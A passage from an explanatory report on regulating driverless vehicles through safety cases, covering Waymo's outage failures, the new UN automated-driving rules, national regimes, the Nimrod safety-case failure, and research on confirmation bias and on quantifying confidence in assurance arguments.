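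The claim about handling dark signals therefore mostly held. The failure was probably in a claim that remote staff would answer promptly, which assumed that not too many cars would need help at once. The checks dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, but those outages were poor evidence about a large one. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up when 19 arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the queue grows by five every minute, and a car that asks for help after 55 minutes waits about 14 minutes.

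Waymo could have found this limit without driving, by estimating how many requests a large outage would produce and rehearsing with its staff. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. At about 2:20, firefighters had already had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic near the burning substation. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. One city staff member spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline, mostly on hold. A stopped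 Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that drove in the area, although some had ordinary causes such as congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage is a poor measure of harm, because one car stopped in front of an ambulance matters more than dozens that briefly hold up traffic. The cars also got in one another's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis arguing that this problem is hard to resolve if Waymo treats each car as independent.

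Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off. Staying out of those areas avoided the immediate problem but did not show that the company could handle another large outage. By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area had lost power. Its filing describes these changes but no exercise to test them. San Francisco wants companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow.

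Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for state standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). An alert about dark traffic lights would not help with holiday crowds if the lights were working.

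## What do regulators require, and how do they check it?

US federal officials began examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses only after the cars had driven past some. Regulators in many other countries want to see the evidence before a vehicle goes into service. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes these rules as built around a safety case. All hospital shuttle details and numbers in this section are illustrative.

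### Two UN instruments

The forum adopted two texts with similar technical content but different legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country decides whether and how to write into law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

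Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of treaty members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system, and monitoring in service (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach suits vehicles that may meet millions of different situations, but it leaves much more to the judgement of whoever reads the evidence.

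### What the manufacturer has to show

The safety case has to describe the system and its operational design domain (ODD), explain how the design keeps people safe, and set out claims, arguments and evidence. The January draft of the GTR set a general standard that an automated driving system (ADS) should perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objected that the draft did not define how well a careful driver performs. In July the UN group discussed guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Waymo could use its model of an attentive driver, while another company might model a driver who reacts more slowly. The assessor therefore has to judge both the chosen driver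 model and the vehicle's performance against it.

The draft also said that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions". The industry group called this unachievable, since any sensor can be blocked and any vehicle needs room to stop. But a shuttle that hits someone who steps out half a metre ahead has arguably not caused the collision, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a cause. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would address this at the approval stage by requiring the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the ADS contributed, to show how the final version deals with the problem.

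Authorities also audit the safety management system. They cannot read a new safety case for every software release, so they depend on the company's own procedures to catch a bad release. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that a good process does not set a minimum level of safety for the vehicle, and that the draft did not say how often audits should happen or clearly specify what qualifications auditors need.

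Another dispute is over who should do the audit. Under one proposal, the authority that certifies a company's management systems would also have to approve its vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry associations told the UN working party in September that companies would then need two or three approvals of the same system. The extra approvals would add cost, but separate authorities could each miss a mismatch between a company's procedures and a vehicle's safety case. For example, one might approve a procedure for checking camera updates while the other approves a vehicle whose safety case assumes a stricter procedure.

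The third subject is the credibility of the test environments. Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer has to document the purpose and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The shuttle's developers might have to state that they have compared their simulator with track tests only on dry roads. An assessor could then reject simulated wet-road results without having to discover that limitation independently. The draft also required records of the qualifications of people who work on the simulation, which the industry group considered excessive. Those records are less informative than a comparison between simulated and real braking, though they might help explain a poor match between the two.

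### How an assessor can test the case

In November 2025, Canada submitted a paper on "Verification of traceability of safety claims" to the drafting group, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Traceability is well suited to inspection because an assessor can check it on a sample. For the shuttle, the assessor might pick the claim about people hidden by parked ambulances and ask to see the requirement, the test, the raw result and the software version that day. If the team takes two weeks to find these records, the links between them probably did not exist when the managers approved the release.

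The assessor can also order confirmatory tests. Under the draft guidance, assessors choose scenarios based on the vehicle's features, its ODD and the scenarios in its safety case, and may also consider the manufacturer's claims. They may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and may use simulation if the scenario is within the simulator's demonstrated scope. Under the GTR, each country decides whether to run such tests.

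A few tests cannot establish a low failure rate, but a single failure can cast serious doubt on a claimed one. If the shuttle passes 20 confirmatory tests, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 14% of the time. If the developers correctly claim one collision in 10,000 encounters of that kind, the chance of any collision in 20 tests is only about 0.2%, so a collision would be strong evidence that the claim is false or that the developers tested easier situations. Assessors should therefore choose tests where the argument looks weakest, such as a wheelchair user emerging from behind an ambulance in low sun, instead of repeating a demonstration the company has rehearsed.

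Test coverage is harder to check. The European Commission proposed that assessors consider the operating environment, the vehicle's behaviours, the kinds of scenario, the traffic rules and how these depend on one another. It acknowledged that none of these is enough on its own. It set no minimum percentage for coverage, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same tests.

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety events. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that its damage threshold, a tow-away, is a poor indicator of severity. Jang's finding that companies tow automated cars after slight damage supports the second point. However, a broad threshold leaves companies less room to decide that an event was too minor to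 report.

Crashes also reveal danger late, so the Commission has studied leading indicators, which are measures that could warn of danger earlier. Its researchers used American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They scored how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both scores are good, but crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most of the alarms from either measure could still be false.

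### What the new rules leave open

The latest version of the official guidance is dated 13 November 2026. It covers the safety case, the management system, test environments and monitoring, and is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

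In September, Britain submitted a paper showing that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. A query on the shuttle's trace graph would find the same traceability gap between requirements and tests. An authority might assume that an unmatched requirement is left to the manufacturer and never check it.

The first version also does not address remote assistance, which the drafting group listed for later work. This is a serious omission because failures of remote assistance contributed to both Waymo's January school bus incident and its problems during the San Francisco power cut. Another British paper suggests considering rules for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive.

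Japan has asked the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. Its paper lists the problems as limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The usual safety argument is also harder to apply to such a system, because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to make claims about. The group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, and companies may well ask for approval of end-to-end vehicles before then.

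### Europe, China and Britain

The EU already had a similar system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires the manufacturer to show in documents that the system is free of unreasonable risk. National authorities, or the testing organisations that work for them (called technical services), assess the evidence. Germany's authority, the KBA, requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before it will approve a small production series, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

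Approving a vehicle for use in several countries is difficult because their traffic rules differ. The European Transport Safety Council argues that an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle follows another country's rules, and wants tests on that country's roads. This is sensible for behaviour that depends on local signs and habits, but tests of how the vehicle responds to a failed computer should need much less repetition.

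China has chosen more detailed rules. Its representative said the national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional provisions. That regulation, GB 44721:2026, is a mandatory standard published on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on one. If the person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the vehicle must reduce the risk by itself and be capable of changing lanes to do so. Inspectors can check that capability directly, but a lane change may be the wrong response on some roads, which is a common problem with prescriptive rules.

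Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. Services with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also need a licensed operator. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

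The Act makes it a crime for the responsible companies to give officials false safety information or to withhold information they must provide, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. This matters for a safety case because assessors see mostly what the company shows them. After the Cruise crash, the regulator complained about the company's disclosures as well as its car's driving.

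### Who reads the case, and when?

European rules require type approval, in which an authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents before the manufacturer may sell that type. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can test the vehicles, investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards.

| System | Who examines the evidence | When |
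|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority, with technical services | Before approval, then through reports from service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority or its technical service | Before approval, then through reports from service |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government | Before authorisation, then while the vehicle is in use |
| US federal system | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it investigates | Usually after a problem appears |
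| California | The state, from a description of the safety case | At each stage of its permits |

American law makes it hard to copy the UN rules. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. A requirement that a safety case be convincing would not be objective in this sense, unlike a requirement that a wheel stay attached at a given load. The industry group therefore suggests putting safety cases in a separate kind of federal regulation that deals with documents and reporting. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

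The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for vehicles with an automated driving system. Critics object that companies would not have to submit these cases routinely, so NHTSA, the federal regulator, might not see one until after a serious crash.

Supporters of self-certification reply that reviewing every safety case in advance would delay vehicles that could save lives. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made this argument about the GTR, adding that audits would let NHTSA concentrate on vehicles in service where problems appear. Waymo's school bus fault gives the argument some support, because the fault came from a software update and a single review before the service began could not have found it.

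NHTSA could require companies to submit a safety case without having to approve it. It could collect every case, let the vehicles launch, and audit a few of the cases. Submission would at least create a dated record of the company's claims, so that nobody could improve the argument after an accident. A company worried about trade secrets could submit only a hash of the file and hand over the contents on request. This would cost almost nothing, but it would be a much weaker check than having someone read the case.

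### Ships and drones

The country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its safety certificates, but often delegates the technical checks to a classification society, a private body that also sets engineering rules for ships. The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032, giving authorities time to learn from real voyages. Road regulators have less opportunity for such a trial period because companies already run large driverless fleets.

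European drone rules are a better model for deciding how much to check. Low-risk flights need no individual permission. For riskier flights, operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment to rate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The rating determines how strong the safety measures must be and who has to vouch for them. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator declares that a measure is adequate. At the middle level, the operator supplies evidence, and at the highest, a competent third party checks it.

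For the shuttle, this approach would let the developers declare that their floor markings are visible, but require an outsider to check the emergency brakes. Its weakness is that every later check depends on the initial rating. If the operator underestimates how many people are below a drone's route, those checks will be too lenient.

### Can authorities test an argument?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR envisages. Its members would benefit from lighter review, and it offers no staffing figures, but the workload does look daunting. If a safety case had 1,000 claims and an assessor needed four hours to trace each one to its evidence, four assessors working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks. The developer might release several new versions in that time. The UN group still lists the treatment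 of system updates as future work.

Authorities can reduce the work of checking a safety case by sampling its claims, as long as they choose the sample themselves and concentrate on claims that could get someone killed if false. They can also use technical services for their expertise. However, manufacturers usually pay these services and can often choose among them and among national authorities, so a service has some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

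Mutual recognition avoids the waste of dozens of countries repeating the same assessment, but one weak assessment could put a vehicle on the roads of all of them, and the receiving countries might lack the staff to notice. At the January drafting session, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that only receive approved vehicles. Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

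Assessors are also limited by what companies let them access. To check whether the shuttle's simulator overstates how well its brakes work, an assessor needs the raw track data and the ability to run new scenarios on the simulator, as well as the printed arguments and summary tables. Regulators may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers fear that assessors who also see competitors' systems could leak secrets or judge one company by another's methods. Confidentiality agreements can deal with leaks. The second fear is less persuasive, because an assessor who has seen a better way to find hidden pedestrians has good reason to ask why a company doesn't use it.

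Volkswagen's diesel cars show why assessors need to run their own tests. The cars passed official laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. Researchers exposed the excess emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads. A driverless vehicle's test results could also mislead assessors, without anyone intending it, if engineers had tuned the vehicle for years on the scenarios in its own safety case.

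## How far can the argument itself be trusted?

Regulators increasingly rely on safety cases, but managers and advisers can approve one that is badly wrong. The best-documented example concerns the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. (All hospital shuttle numbers in this section are illustrative.)

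### What the Nimrod safety case missed

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides those who now write such documents, compares several of its statements with the facts:

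| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire started | The compartment had neither |
| A hot-air pipe there was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
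| A fuel coupling would leak once per million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 |

If the leak rate in the last row applies to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

The safety case also missed the most likely source of the fuel. During refuelling, a valve could release excess fuel that would run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in near the hot pipe. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow more likely than a leak, so every part of the aircraft may have worked as designed, and an analysis limited to component failures would not have found this danger.

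Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But British Aerospace did not permanently fit the refuelling equipment until about 1989, which means that many of those years provided no evidence about it. Crews and maintenance staff could have corrected the statements about the pipe and the missing fire protection, but they did not help write the safety case, and few knew it existed.

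BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, including the fatal one, and did not tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry's team later classed that hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. A measure of completeness like Aurora's would have shown that the work was unfinished, but it would also have risen when the fatal hazard was closed as "tolerable".

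### Does arguing for safety cause bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, examined their use in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove safety will concentrate on evidence that supports it and interpret other evidence in its favour.

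Engineers who have to show that the hospital shuttle is safe may dismiss its detector's failures in low winter sun because such light is rare. If they instead had to explain how the shuttle could kill someone, they would probably work out how many hours of low sun the hospital gets in December.

Leveson also says in her slides that the Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. That overstates the inquiry's findings. Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws introduced at three times, years of cuts and reorganisation, and how this particular safety case was written. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

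Leveson wants engineers to look for dangers while they design a system. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk in which Leveson called it futile to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe. The talk's slides describe an analysis of an American missile defence system that found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, all the components worked as intended.

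This is good evidence that looking for danger is worthwhile, but much weaker evidence against safety cases, because a safety case can include the same analysis. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop safety case methods, reject criticism that assumes engineers write safety cases only after the design is finished, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Leveson wrote that people who have to follow a specific process are not subject to the bias, because they do not choose which information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem.

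How well a rule guards against confirmation bias probably depends on what it requires. If a rule requires fire suppression in a particular compartment, an inspector can look inside and check. But a rule that requires a hazard analysis still leaves engineers to decide which hazards are credible, and confirmation bias can affect that decision. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Developers therefore need other people to challenge the argument.

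### Who should challenge the argument?

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules at the HSE, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias matters, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by a regulator. The review says Leveson's paper pays too little attention to the regulator's role.

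The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. QinetiQ was a separate company, but it had never clarified its role and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. A former railway inspector had already made a similar complaint to an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

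For the shuttle, an assessor should also check the claims against what people who work on the route say. A porter, for example, may know that staff push beds down the middle of the lane whenever the pavement is icy. If that contradicts a claim, the assessor needs enough authority to delay the launch.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases". Driverless vehicle companies mostly write their own already, so the first recommendation would change little for them. A new name might remind authors to look for danger, but it would not remove a company's financial interest in launching.

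The company could also have a second team argue that the system is dangerous, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a "counter case". The team might try to show that the shuttle will hit a wheelchair user before the end of winter. If it can describe a plausible sequence of events, the developers have to show that the sequence cannot happen or is rare enough to accept. A failure to find one is reassuring only if the team had enough time, skill and access to the evidence, and was motivated to find one.

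### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt part of an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false. The claim that the shuttle's detector works throughout its operational design domain (ODD) might face these:

| Defeater (illustrative) | Kind | Response |
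|---|---|---|
| The detector missed people in nine of 300 approaches in low sun | Rebutting | Exclude low sun from the ODD, or add a radar and test again |
| All 2,000 successful recordings come from dry summer days | Undercutting | Record approaches in rain and in winter |
| Everyone in the recordings was a member of staff who knew about the test | Undercutting | Record patients and visitors who give consent |
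| A passing tram could hide a person | Undercutting | None, because the campus has no trams |

The last row records why someone dismissed this danger, so if the city later builds a tramline through the campus, readers can see that the reason no longer holds.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their report for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. It contains templates for arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes after deployment, and list likely defeaters for each. The researchers held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for more defeaters.

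The templates use claims, arguments and evidence, a notation similar in purpose to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It allows five kinds of step, called blocks. Each needs a "side claim" that explains why the step is valid:

| Block | Shuttle example (illustrative) | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | "Acceptably safe" becomes "less than one serious injury per 10 million km" | This limit is strict enough for a hospital |
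| Decomposition | Divide the injury claim by hazard | The list of hazards is complete, and the combined risk is within the limit |
| Substitution | Argue about the simulated shuttle in place of the real one | The two behave alike in the relevant scenarios |
| Calculation | Work out the stopping distance from speed and braking | The formula applies to a loaded shuttle on a wet road |
| Evidence incorporation | Use a test report to support the detector claim | The report is trustworthy and measures the right thing |

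Side claims are useful because they state what an author might otherwise take for granted. In the Nimrod safety case, a side claim that the aircraft still matched its documents might have prompted someone to check. The researchers say diagrams often omit side claims to save space, but a real safety case has to include and justify them.

The templates draw on Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and assessing assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) separate several questions that reviewers often mix together. The first is whether the argument is logically sound, so that the top claim follows if everything below it holds. They also ask what doubts people have raised, how the case's developers resolved them, and whether the risk from any remaining doubts is acceptable. They treat numerical confidence as a separate question.

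Keeping a record of resolved defeaters makes it harder to ignore an awkward fact, but it cannot show that reviewers have found every defeater. Language models can suggest more, although people still have to judge the suggestions. A method from ecology can estimate how many are missing. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 defeaters while the other finds 10, with six in common. Together they have found 16 different defeaters. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about half of the total. This suggests a total of about 20, with about four still undiscovered. But if the reviewers trained together and tend to miss the same defeaters, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

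### Can confidence be a number?

Suppose the shuttle's top claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and the developers are 95% confident in each. If the ten are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, they would need 99.5% confidence in each supporting claim. With 100 supporting claims at 95%, the chance that all are true would be 0.6%.

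The claims may not be independent, so if each of the ten is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are all true or all false together, and 50% if no two can be false at once.

Dependence between pieces of evidence is more dangerous when they all support the same claim. Suppose ten tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a faulty brake controller. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly pass it is about one in 10 trillion. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the team installed the wrong software on the test vehicle, in which case all ten tests would pass. The chance of ten false passes becomes about one in 100. An eleventh test on the same vehicle would hardly reduce this risk, but checking the software's hash would.

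Similarly, the three organisations involved with the Nimrod all assumed it was "safe anyway", so their approvals were not three independent checks.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. In a Bayesian network, each node represents something uncertain, and tables give the probability of each node for every state of the nodes it depends on. A very small network for the detector might depend on two questions. The developers are 80% confident that the recordings resemble service conditions and 95% confident that the results are accurate:

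| Recordings resemble service? | Results accurate? | Chance of this combination | Chance that the detector meets its requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 76% | 99% |
| Yes | No | 4% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 19% | 50% |
| No | No | 1% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 87%. The network makes the reasoning explicit, but the numbers in the last column are guesses. If the detector had a 10% chance of working when the recordings do not resemble service conditions, the total would fall to 80%.

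Dempster–Shafer theory lets people state how much they do not know. An engineer might assign 60% belief to the detector working and 10% to it failing, and leave 30% uncommitted because there were few tests. If a second report gives the same figures, the theory's usual combination rule multiplies the figures, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Belief that the detector works rises to 82%, and the uncommitted part falls to 10%. This is reasonable if the reports are independent. But if the second report only reanalyses the recordings used in the first, the rule produces the same increase even though there is no new evidence.

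### What happened when NASA researchers tested the methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered the example to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example they considered unsuitable for the test.

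| What Graydon and Holloway changed | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for removing one of 21 hazards went from strong to very weak | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| They then counted 19 of those hazards as one, with the same system and evidence | 76.5% | 7.9% |
| In another technique, trust that the hazard list was complete fell from 85% to 0.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

In the first row, a serious problem with one hazard barely lowers overall confidence because the results for the others are good. In the second, confidence falls sharply because someone has labelled the same dangers differently. The last row is the strangest, because a person who is almost certain that the hazard list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

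These examples do not show that probability theory is wrong, or that the techniques usually give bad answers. Graydon and Holloway argue that the people who propose a technique have to show that it is trustworthy. They found only two attempts to test one with people:

| Participants | What they did | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 master's students | Judged the strength of short arguments, some of them twice | The technique differed from the students' judgements about as much as the students differed from themselves | The researchers used the same data to set up the technique and to test it |
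| 21 safety experts | Watched a presentation and answered a survey | 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral | This measured their opinions, not their accuracy |

The techniques may also take too much work. One of them requires nine probabilities for each step in the argument, so a safety case with 1,000 steps would require 9,000, and nobody has a reliable source for most of them.

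Bloomfield and Rushby's later approach avoids some of these problems by calculating probabilities only for arguments that are already logically sound. Under that rule, the developers would have to deal with the weak evidence for one hazard before calculating anything, so good evidence about other hazards could not hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers as useful mainly for less critical systems, where developers can save effort by accepting less confidence, and for assessing remaining doubts. The restriction is sensible, but developers still need a way to get the probabilities.

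Bloomfield and colleagues are similarly cautious in the defence templates. A claim can carry a statistical confidence, which is then adjusted for other doubts, but they call the method of adjustment "very much a research topic". In many cases they expect reviewers to resolve the defeaters and describe their confidence in words, such as "adequate".

The distinction between statistical and other doubts is especially important for learned components. The shuttle's 2,000 successful approaches, if independent, show with 95% confidence that its detector fails in fewer than 0.15% of approaches like those. They do not show whether a result from staff in July also holds for patients in December, or whether "a person" in the requirement includes someone lying under a blanket on a trolley. A single percentage for the detector would combine the measurement with guesses about those two questions, and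 readers could not tell how much each contributed.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson writes in her slides that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and Wilkinson agrees that there have been few rigorous studies. Habli and colleagues also found very little research on the question. They point out that other safety activities face the same doubts, so researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

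Accident records are unlikely to settle how far a safety argument can be trusted. Leveson claimed in a 2011 paper that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. But the data Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents became rarer under those rules.

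Disasters are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry without safety cases averages one disaster every 30 years. If it introduces safety cases and they have no effect, it still has a 37% chance of going the next 30 years without a disaster. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate well with major accidents. For example, a company can prevent most falls on a platform and still have a gas explosion.

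The main study that Wilkinson cites is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved the identification and control of hazards, largely because companies had to examine their operations systematically, some for the first time. Opinions were more mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings are plausible, but they concern perceived benefits. They also reflect the whole change in regulation, including new duties and stronger inspection, so they do not isolate the effect of writing an argument.

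*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known about how safety experts viewed the benefits and problems of safety cases. Surveys can help, but engineers may overestimate the value of safety cases if they have spent years writing them, or underestimate it if they dislike paperwork.

Researchers could much more easily test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. They could plant 20 known faults in the evidence for a realistic system, then randomly give reviewers either a structured argument or the same evidence in ordinary reports. They could also ask some reviewers to look for reasons the system is dangerous. If reviewers with the structured argument found 14 faults on average and the others found eight, that would be direct evidence of a benefit. If they found fewer but felt more confident, the result would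 support Haddon-Cave's warning that a complicated diagram can give false comfort.
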